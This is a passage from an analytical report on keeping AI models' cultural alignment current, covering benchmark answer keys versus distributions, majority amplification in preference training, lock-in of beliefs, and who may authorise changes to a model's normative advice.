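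The main evidence on the answer key is the audit that Bagheri Nezhad cites. In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) examined 105 text-only datasets for testing cultural alignment. Two of the researchers labelled each dataset independently, and a third settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve. The researchers judged whether a dataset allows for differences within a group by how it scores models. Datasets that measure accuracy against a typical answer generally counted as majority-focused, and those that compare distributions of answers as diversity-aware. Of the 105 datasets, 102 (97.1 percent) were majority-focused. The exceptions were GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and one half of KorNAT, a Korean benchmark, and all three deal with values.

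The figure overstates how many datasets erase disagreement. A single answer is often reasonable, and the 102 datasets include tests of classical Chinese and medieval Hebrew, as well as the other half of KorNAT, which covers common knowledge. They also include CDEval, whose questions offer two reasonable actions and treat neither as correct.

Wu and colleagues also recorded how each dataset defines its cultural group. Region appears in 80 datasets and language in 61, but religion in only 8 and ethnicity in 7. These counts may matter more than the 97.1 percent, because nobody can use a benchmark without data on religion to check whether an update made a model worse for a religious minority.

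They used Singapore to show what datasets with such gaps can miss. In a 2025 study by the country's media regulator and the organisation Humane Intelligence, 362 experts tested four models in nine Asian countries and found 3,222 instances of cultural bias. One model, for example, attributed higher crime rates to areas such as Little India. Only six of the 105 datasets cover Singapore, and all six focus on the majority. None covers gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status or stereotypes. The case is stronger evidence that datasets leave out groups and topics than that answer keys based on the majority's view cause harm, since an ordinary test with one right answer could have caught the claim about crime.

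Wu and colleagues then tested a simple remedy. They asked Mistral-7B to predict answers to 1,949 survey questions in seven Southeast Asian countries, first with a prompt that named the country and then with an added line about being aware of the country's subcultures and minorities. The line reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of the gap between two sets of answer shares, by only 3.97 percent (from 0.4004 to 0.3845). Any wording that made the model less certain might have had the same effect, and the test included no comparison to rule this out.

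The audit found an imbalance at a single point in time. It didn't track any benchmark or model across updates, so it can't show whether majority answers are becoming more entrenched. Wu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems fit majority views more and more closely, but they argue for it using the example of Singaporean food and did not measure it.

### A new key can be further off than an old distribution

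Suppose 60 percent of people in Chengdu once preferred the first of two replies to the depressed friend, and 40 percent the second. The split is now 45 to 55. With two options, the distribution distance is the difference in the share choosing either one.

| What the benchmark stores | Share for the first reply | Distance from today's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Old majority key | 100% | 0.55 |
| Refreshed majority key | 0% | 0.45 |
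| Old distribution | 60% | 0.15 |
| Refreshed distribution | 45% | 0 |

Refreshing the key requires a new round of annotation and removes only 0.10 of the error. If the maintainer had kept the original distribution, the error would have been 0.40 lower without a new round. The refreshed key is further from current opinion than the old key was from opinion at the time that key was made, because the community is now more evenly divided.

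An up-to-date key is off by the minority's share and an old distribution is off by the amount opinion has drifted, so the old distribution is closer as long as the drift is smaller than today's minority. If 95 percent of people now agree, an up-to-date key is off by only 0.05, and if opinion has drifted by 0.10, the old distribution is worse. Sampling error doesn't change the result in the Chengdu case. Even if a panel of 100 had overstated the original 60 percent by 10 points, the old distribution would be off by 0.25, against 0.45 for the up-to-date key.

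### Preference training enlarges a majority

Storing the distribution helps only if training preserves it, and ordinary preference training doesn't. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the usual methods produce when raters disagree. If a share $p$ of raters prefers reply A to reply B, and the model initially had no preference, training aims for the ratio

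$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives a reply and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. Developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power or higher.

| Raters who prefer A | Trained model gives A ($\beta=0.1$) |
|---|---|
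| 80% | 99.9999% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 45% | 12% |

Refreshing the data changes which answer dominates the model's replies, but one answer still dominates. In the Chengdu example, opinion moves by 15 points, from 60 percent to 45, while the model's behaviour moves by 86 points. The view of the 40 percent minority is almost absent from the replies before the update, and the view of the new 45 percent minority is almost absent after it.

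The formula describes ideal training, which real training may not reach. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran controlled experiments with CDEval, which includes questions such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the schedule open. They trained copies of Llama-3.1 to favour one side of a value dimension, such as individual choice over group obligations. To imitate disagreement among raters, they reversed the preferred option on a random 25 or 45 percent of the training questions. They then asked new questions without stating a view and counted how often the model favoured the majority's side. Before training, it did so half the time on average.

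| Split in the training data | Weakest training | Strongest training |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 47% | 70% |

With strong training, the model's default was the same whether all the raters agreed or a quarter of them disagreed. When the raters split 55/45, the model still clearly defaulted to the majority's answer, though less strongly. The strongest setting corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.001, far outside the usual range, but the raters' preferences also produced weaker training signals than Slocum and colleagues assume, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Many of the trained models also put little probability on either answer letter, which makes the multiple-choice figures less reliable. The models trained on unanimous preferences showed the same shift in their free-form answers.

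Training on one view can also make a model worse at giving the other view on request. In a separate experiment with unanimous labels, Llama-3.1 could take either side when instructed on 88 percent of questions before training, but on only 0.9 percent afterwards. The loss was much smaller when the model wrote its own answers. When asked to argue for the side it had been trained against, it scored 5.12 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, down from 6.28 before training. This matters because the cheapest updates in the previous section rely on the model following a prompt that names a country or states a norm.

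Dierking and colleagues repaired most of the damage by training the model to recognise which option matches which view. The model could then take either side on 95 percent of questions, while its default stayed on the trained side on 90 percent. A developer can restore access to minority answers this way without changing the default. Changing the default needs a different training goal. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts so that developers can control variety separately. One setting reproduces the raters' shares exactly if the original model was neutral. In practice, they got the best results between that setting and ordinary training, because too much variety lowered quality.

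Another method lets the developer set how often each view should appear and penalises the model for departing from those shares. Dierking and colleagues tried it in two small experiments, and the model's answers moved closer to the target in both. Developers could take the target shares from the distribution of answers recorded in a benchmark. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a third approach, which trains a separate scoring program for each group of raters and so can represent only the groups that took part.

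*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites research showing that a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, cannot recover variety lost in training.

### A reused key favours uniform models

Other developers may then use the same benchmark to choose between models. Suppose every item divides the community 60 to 40. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 100 percent, while a model that matches the community exactly, giving each answer as often as people do, scores about 60 percent. A developer who picks the higher score therefore picks the model that never gives the minority's answer, and using the score as a training target pushes models further toward giving only the majority's answer.

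We don't know how often this happens, because published work on cultural benchmarks rarely shows how developers use the scores. But some benchmarks already contain model output. GPT-4 wrote CDEval's questions and research students then reviewed them, so the range of situations in the test depends partly on what one model generated.

### Model text in people's writing

Model output can also enter later data through people who write with a model's help. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each wrote about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans, even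 when describing their own food and festivals. The suggestions also sped up the Americans more than the Indians. The experiment covered four short texts in English, so it doesn't show whether people keep the style when they write without suggestions.

Editing removes only part of a model's influence. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to suit their personal style. The edited texts were more alike than texts people had written unaided, and each person's edited text was closer to other people's edited texts than to that person's own unaided writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models instead revised 86 essays that people wrote in 2021. Every model tested moved the essays in the same direction and made them less diverse.

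Research papers show a similar change in style. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before and after the release of ChatGPT. Many of the changes matched those a model made when it improved 3,000 human-written passages. In a small pilot, readers found the improved passages clearer and more exciting. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Writers therefore have good reasons to accept help that makes writing as a whole less varied.

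Except for the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, these studies measured style or ideas rather than cultural norms. Longer words and less varied vocabulary in a paper, for example, don't show that its writer has adopted a majority's view of marriage.

The effect on training data is clearer when models learn directly from model output. Earlier work cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that rare content gradually disappears when models are repeatedly trained this way. Minority practices are often rare in text, so they are probably among the first to disappear.

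The same problem can affect a refresh if annotators paste items into a chatbot. Suppose that in the community that has moved from 60/40 to 45/55, a fifth of the panel's answers come from the current model, which nearly always gives the old majority's answer. The panel then records 56 percent for that answer (0.8 × 45 plus 0.2 × 100), and the key stays the same. If the developer trains a new model from a neutral start on those answers, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and the next panel uses that model in the same way, the old key remains through four refreshes and changes at the fifth. If three-tenths of the answers come from the model, the key never changes, and the recorded share settles at about 61 percent for an answer that only 45 percent of people prefer. These figures are invented, but they show how a regularly updated benchmark could keep an outdated majority's answer.

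### The lock-in hypothesis

In that example, people's opinions don't change in response to the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if they do. Models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to other people and then learn from the people they have influenced. The researchers propose that this loop reduces the variety of beliefs until one set becomes dominant and hard to change.

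Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and a group of people who are all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations and also listens to the adviser, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat the adviser as an independent source, although its advice already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The adviser then learns from their increased confidence. In a group of $N$ members, including the adviser, beliefs settle on a false value when

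$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the adviser's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the adviser. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough, where 1 would mean trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The result is less directly relevant to norms, because the model assumes a true value that people fail to find, while opinion on how to comfort a friend has no such value.

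Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents. Each agent held an opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all their opinions, then updated their own opinions. On every topic, the group ended up near one extreme. In one run, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agents were copies of one model, followed instructions on how far to trust the authority, and received no outside evidence. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but not that people would behave the same way.

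For field data, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users of a free chatbot site over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of one of these models, though some other measures gave unclear results for one switch.

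A further analysis followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for user identity. All six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because something else may have changed on the same dates. They also measured the range of concepts in people's messages, which can narrow when people use a chatbot for fewer tasks, even if their beliefs stay the same. The study doesn't show whether minority groups gave up their norms.

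### When one answer is right

Some questions have one right answer, and recording disagreement about them would only preserve mistakes. If 30 percent of annotators misremember the date of a festival, the benchmark should contain the correct date. Wu and colleagues accept a single answer for basic rules, such as the dress code at a mosque in Dubai, and for situations where a mistake could have serious consequences. They also recommend the majority's answer when a system knows nothing about the user. This fallback is reasonable, but it makes the majority's answer the default, so the model should drop it once the user provides more information.

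Even when a rule is firm, the reference answer may need more than one line. One of their examples is the question of where to buy beer in Saudi Arabia. The majority-focused answer is that alcohol is illegal, while the diversity-aware answer adds that a shop in Riyadh's diplomatic quarter now sells it to non-Muslim diplomats. The fuller answer is also more current, and a maintainer who checked only whether the general ban still held would have missed the change.

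Disagreement among annotators can also be noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on about 37 percent of examples in a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this probably reflects random error. Favouring the majority then removes mistakes. The repeat questions and group comparisons from re-annotation help distinguish this noise from real division. If people often reverse their own answers and no group differs from the rest, the question probably needs rewriting.

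Each item can then be labeled by the kind of question it asks. Questions about facts and formal rules get an answer key that includes any exceptions, while questions about manners and opinions get a distribution of answers. The wording matters too, because "What do most people in Chengdu do?" has one right answer even when "What should I do?" does not.

A model also has to give each user a usable reply, and reciting survey shares to someone worried about a friend would be unhelpful. It can suggest one option and mention the other, or ask about the friend. Dierking and colleagues point out that the shares need to hold only across all conversations on a topic, so the model doesn't have to change its advice each time someone repeats a question.

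### Checks at each release

A maintainer can look for entrenchment by running the same checks on every new version of the benchmark and the model.

| Check | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution score | Recorded answer shares with the shares the model predicts and the shares in its own replies | The predictions are accurate but the replies are nearly all the same |
| Subgroups | Each group's results before and after the update | The average rises while one group's score falls |
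| Missing groups | The groups among the annotators with the groups in the population | A group has no annotators and therefore no score |
| Minority answers | Their share in the population and in the model's replies, version by version | The share falls faster in the replies |
| Access on request | Replies when the prompt states a minority view | The model gives the majority's answer anyway |
| Default country | How often each country appears when the prompt names none | One country's share grows |

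The distribution score needs both comparisons because a model may correctly report that people are divided and still always recommend the same thing. The overall score can also rise while the score for a subgroup falls. Suppose a majority group makes up 80 percent of a community. If a model's score rises from 90 to 95 percent for that group and falls from 40 to 25 percent for everyone else, the overall score rises from 80 to 81 percent.

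Minority answers can also become rarer because people have changed their minds, so the maintainer has to compare the model with a fresh survey. If a minority answer falls from 40 percent to 37 in the population but from 20 percent to 5 in the model's replies, the change in the population explains little of the model's decline. About 75 replies from each version of the model give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 20 percent to 5. If the survey's telephone and online answers differ among people of similar age and background, model output may be affecting the survey data.

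These checks can show that minority answers are becoming rarer, but not whether maintenance is slowing the decline or causing it. To find out, a developer could take three identical copies of a model, leave one alone, update the second with refreshed majority keys, and update the third with refreshed distributions. After several rounds of updates, the developer would compare how often each copy gives minority answers with how common those answers are in the population. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on cultural norms.

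## Decide which changes a model should follow

The maintenance described so far assumes that a model should follow when a community's views change. That is easy to accept when people start messaging before they phone, but much harder when a majority begins to approve of treating a minority badly. A developer then has to separate the model's descriptions of a society from its advice to people and its actions on their behalf, because an update can change either.

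### Describing a norm without adopting it

Suppose that in one country, 38 percent of adults in 2021 thought a landlord may turn away a tenant because of the tenant's religion, and 56 percent think so in 2026. Each survey reached 1,500 people, which gives the change a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance can't explain the 18-point rise. A religious minority makes up a tenth of the population. Only 6 percent of its members accept the practice, compared with about 62 percent of everyone else.

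| Request to the model | What the new survey should change |
|---|---|
| A student asks how many people accept the practice | The figure, which is now 56 percent, or 6 percent within the minority |
| A woman from the minority asks whether she will have trouble finding a flat | The warning, which should be stronger |
| A landlord asks whether it is all right to turn her away | The account of what other people think, but not automatically the advice |
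| A letting agency asks for a list of applicants sorted by religion | Nothing, unless the developer has decided to adopt the majority's view |

A developer who kept the old figure out of sympathy for the minority would not help its members. The survey measures how many people approve of refusing to rent to them, not how often landlords refuse, but the woman looking for a flat still needs to know that attitudes have hardened. If the landlord asks whether he should refuse, the model can't settle that with the percentage of people who approve.

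OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should state clearly that "fundamental human rights violations", such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. One sample question is about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. OpenAI rejects an answer that also says modern courts should probably replace jirgas.

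These rules leave the landlord's case open, because religious discrimination in housing is less extreme than slavery and a model could place it in either category. They also let public opinion affect how much space each view gets, as well as the figures in the answer. OpenAI wants the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If acceptance of turning tenants away rises from 38 to 56 percent, the model may give the arguments for doing so more space, although nobody decided that it should favour them.

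Training a model on the new figures can also shift its advice to landlords, so a benchmark needs separate items for the description and the advice. The maintainer can update the descriptive item as soon as the survey results are available, but should change the advice item only after someone has decided that the advice ought to change.

### Local opinion, fixed limits, consent or moral progress

The case for following current local opinion assumes that an aligned system mirrors its users' beliefs, values and norms. Orlowski and colleagues cite this definition but find it too simple. A company in California has no obvious mandate to overrule people in another country. A model that doesn't follow current opinion usually reflects an older one, which isn't more moral because of its age. In many countries, a model that reflected the opinions of the 1990s would be much less tolerant of gay people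 than the public is now. OpenAI gives a related reason for neutrality, that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and accepts that the model may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong.

In the housing case, the minority is too small for its objections to change the national figure much. If every member objected, national approval would fall only from 56 percent to 55. Opinion can also turn back within a few years, as American attitudes to several groups did, and in the meantime people would have been refused homes because of a temporary shift.

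Fixed limits answer this objection. Anthropic and OpenAI both set some. Wu and colleagues, who want models to show more minority views, caution that cultural alignment has to respect human rights. A limit matters most when the majority no longer wants to protect someone, so it can't depend on a poll. Fixed limits also let a government or business customer know in advance what it can't buy. But the limits that nearly everyone accepts cover extreme cases. OpenAI's list includes persecution and mass surveillance, and someone at the company still has to decide whether a landlord's choice of tenant is close enough to count.

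Others would leave the decision to the people concerned. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that users and other affected people should be central to every stage of building a model. They warn that governments and non-profits may write the dominant view into laws and policies. Orlowski and colleagues add that representing a culture implies giving a complete and authoritative account of it, which they think current models can't do. If developers don't define what they are aligning a model with, its uneven data will determine the result. The best reason to ask people who live with a norm is that they know what it means and bear its consequences.

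It is less clear who counts as the community. If the whole country decides, the landlords win again. Ziems and colleagues draw attention to indirect stakeholders, people affected by a system they don't use, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with a language model. In the housing case, the landlord and the agency are the users, and the tenant may never see the chatbot that helped reject her. Ziems and colleagues suggest asking who is most likely to be harmed and who has little say in the design, which would include the tenant. They concede that there is no formula for deciding whose interests come first.

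*ProgressGym* (2024) proposes that models learn how human morality has changed. It argues that training on present values also spreads present moral blind spots and may help to lock them in. It provides nine centuries of historical text, 18 language models that represent past periods, and three kinds of task. The first tests whether a method can track values as they change, the second tests whether it can predict the next change, and the third concerns the loop in which people and models influence each other. The argument is persuasive because fixing a machine's values to the consensus of 1700 would have built in an acceptance of slavery, and our own consensus is unlikely to be the first without serious mistakes.

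In the housing case, a method that tracks opinion gives 56 percent, and one that extends the trend in a straight line predicts 74 percent by 2031. Neither can identify this as a step backwards without a standard for telling progress from mere change, which a record of past changes doesn't supply. Historical texts also come mostly from people who could write, who were seldom the people hurt by harmful practices. *ProgressGym* may help researchers find out whether a model can follow or anticipate moral change, but a successful forecast would not justify acting on it early.

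Much of this disagreement depends on who bears the burden of a norm. When people in Chengdu come to expect a message before a call, those who hold the norm also live with it, so a model can reasonably follow them. When the burden falls on people who reject the norm, a change in the majority's view is a reason to update the model's description of the norm but a poor reason to change its advice. Some cases remain hard under this rule, such as harsh discipline, where the burden falls on children, who aren't included in surveys of adults.

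### Who can authorise an update

A survey organisation can establish that opinion has changed, and its data should be enough to update a model's description of that opinion, but it has no mandate to decide what advice people receive. Governments can state what the law is, and elected ones can set public policy, but they have no special knowledge of what people value and often stand to gain from a particular answer.

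A community that owns its recordings, stories or judgements can license them on conditions, such as requiring its approval for each new use. This gives it a veto over its own material, though not over what others say about the community. The veto works best for benchmarks and retrieved documents, because a maintainer can delete them. If a model has already trained on the material, its weights keep some of what it learned even after the material is deleted.

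Developers hold most of the practical power, since nobody else can change a closed model. Taking part in annotation doesn't give a community much control. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators apply the labels, but a project manager or client often chooses which values to prioritise. Paying people in Chengdu for a hundred judgements therefore doesn't mean that their community has consented to a change. In the housing case, the survey organisation could approve the new figure on its own, but people from the minority should also have to agree to any change in the advice.

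### When a government defines the culture

In February 2026, OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, as Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026). It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with restrictions on content. A single unnamed source who had worked on the project said the country hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not final. But G42's chairman is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought shares in OpenAI. The people describing the local culture to OpenAI would therefore also be its customer and have ties to one of its investors.

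Both a local dialect and a government's political line can be presented as localisation, but only the dialect clearly comes from the population. An independent survey would normally show whether people hold the views their government attributes to them. Where the law restricts speech, however, people may not answer candidly, so surveys are less reliable in the places where they are most needed.

OpenAI set out its own principles the same day in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The table combines them with the 2025 rules.

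| Part of the model's behaviour | What localisation may change |
|---|---|
| Red lines, such as persecution and mass surveillance | Nothing, in any deployment |
| Substance and balance of facts in consumer ChatGPT | Nothing, except where local law requires an omission |
| Content that local law prohibits | OpenAI may omit it, but each affected answer must state what kind of information is missing and why |
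| Language and tone | Free to vary |
| Viewpoint in products that outside developers build | The developer may set it, within OpenAI's usage policies |

The promises about facts and omissions cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' accounts to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. A version for government use might fall outside the promises. The red lines would still apply to it, but the rule about balance might not. Albergotti reports that the global ChatGPT will remain available in the Emirates, with notices where the law restricts an answer, so residents could compare the two versions.

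That comparison may be less useful to people who can't choose their chatbot. Abu Dhabi's November 2026 agreements with OpenAI include government services and education, according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Citizens and pupils may have to use whatever the state provides. Other governments are likely to want local versions too, since OpenAI aims for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase of its programme. One pilot, in Estonia, adapts ChatGPT for students to local curricula and teaching methods.

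An outside tester could ask the local and global versions the same questions in the same language, then have people from the country, including some who live abroad, mark every difference in fact or emphasis. OpenAI promises to be open about changes but names no independent body to check them.

### How developers revise their rules

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Revisions have no fixed schedule and usually follow public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in other policies, or new products. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026.

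| Revision | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Levels of authority, agents, changes from public input |
| 27 October 2025 | Mental health, emotional reliance on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | Users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | Teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises, the model's limits |

The first three updates came within about 14 weeks, and the fourth came eight months later. OpenAI describes none of them as a review of cultural norms, and its localisation principles don't set a date for one. It has also stopped promising a blog post for every update, so anyone who wants to know what changed has to compare the versions it publishes.

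A new rule doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. OpenAI usually writes its rules for model behaviour up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind them. It has released a set of tests that measure the gap between the rules and how its models behave.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses the text directly in training. The document is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Some limits are fixed, such as a ban on help with biological weapons. Otherwise the company has moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI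 Constitution*.

This difference affects how an outsider would notice a moral change. If a model follows a specific rule for answering the landlord, a new policy shows up as an edit to the text. If the model reasons from general principles, its advice can change from one release to the next while the text stays the same. Testers therefore need to ask every new model the same contested questions and keep the answers. The original version of Anthropic's constitution dates from 2023. Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document", as Storyboard18 reports, which allows for revision but doesn't specify when cultural norms will next be reviewed.

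### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four replies to each and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. People and the model disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement figure is hard to interpret, partly because the model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Model Spec.

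OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It says proposals to change a rule are less likely to succeed the higher the rule ranks in its order of authority, so the public has the most influence over defaults and the least over fixed limits. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English. OpenAI looked for preferences participants shared, left their disagreements for later research, and never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. In the housing case, such a process could easily ignore the tenth of the population that objects. OpenAI calls the exercise a first iteration and gives no date for a second.

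People also disagree about whether a model should represent a subject at all. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), a global survey, found that more than 20 percent of participants in every country it covered thought generative AI should never represent certain aspects of culture, and the share often passed 30 percent. Participants mentioned religious artefacts, language and nationality, and in some countries they named historical traumas that need careful handling. If a consultation only asks people to choose between an old answer and a new one, these participants can't say that the model shouldn't represent the subject.

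Their view is often compatible with OpenAI's guideline that no topic is off limits, under which refusing to discuss something counts as an agenda of its own, even though the two seem to conflict. For example, a model can explain what a sacred object means without producing an image of it.

Participants in all countries also considered an inaccurate result more harmful than no result. OpenAI's rules likewise treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. When a norm has passed its review date, both support having the model say that its information may be old rather than answer confidently from the last survey.

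A repeated consultation should let people raise subjects that the developer hasn't thought of. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) uses answers to an open question about which artefacts, practices or other attributes people consider most important in their culture. The answers come from nine countries, including Indonesia, Mexico and Italy. If a maintainer asked this question every few years, new subjects would appear in the answers before anyone had written a benchmark item about them. The maintainer could combine the question with a fixed set of requests, so that the rounds remain comparable, and show participants the proposed changes before adopting them.

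### A record for one contested update

A decision record shows later maintainers what happened and why. For the housing case, with invented organisations, it might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal A | Report the 2026 survey figure |
| Proposal B | Advise landlords that turning tenants away for their religion is acceptable |
| Evidence of change | Acceptance rose from 38 percent in 2021 to 56 percent in September 2026, with 1,500 respondents each time |
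| People consulted | The survey sample, including 150 members of the minority; two tenants' groups; a landlords' association |
| Dissent | 94 percent of minority respondents did not accept the practice; the tenants' groups opposed B; the landlords' association wanted both proposals |
| Decision | Adopt A, with separate shares for the minority and everyone else; reject B |
| Reason | The cost falls on people who reject the practice |
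| Who approved it | The survey organisation for A; the developer and both tenants' groups for the decision on B |
| Review date | January 2028, or sooner if housing law changes |
| Way to undo it | Restore the previous document in the retrieval collection; keep the old model's answers for comparison |

The review date comes from the earlier formula. Support rose 18 points in five years, or 0.036 a year, so at that rate the figure's error will reach the tolerance of 0.05 after nearly 17 months. If the next survey finds 65 percent support, the maintainer updates the figure again, but the reason for rejecting B still stands. The maintainer would need to reconsider that reason if the minority's view changed or if the consultation turned out to have missed part of the minority.

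Separate entries for the two proposals let a maintainer reverse one without the other. A contested figure should also be stored in a retrieved document rather than the model's weights, because it is easier to undo there. The record should include the dissenters' arguments as well as their numbers, because a reviewer in 2028 may find that the dissenters were right. Where dissent is dangerous, the public copy should describe groups only in general terms and omit anything that could identify a person.
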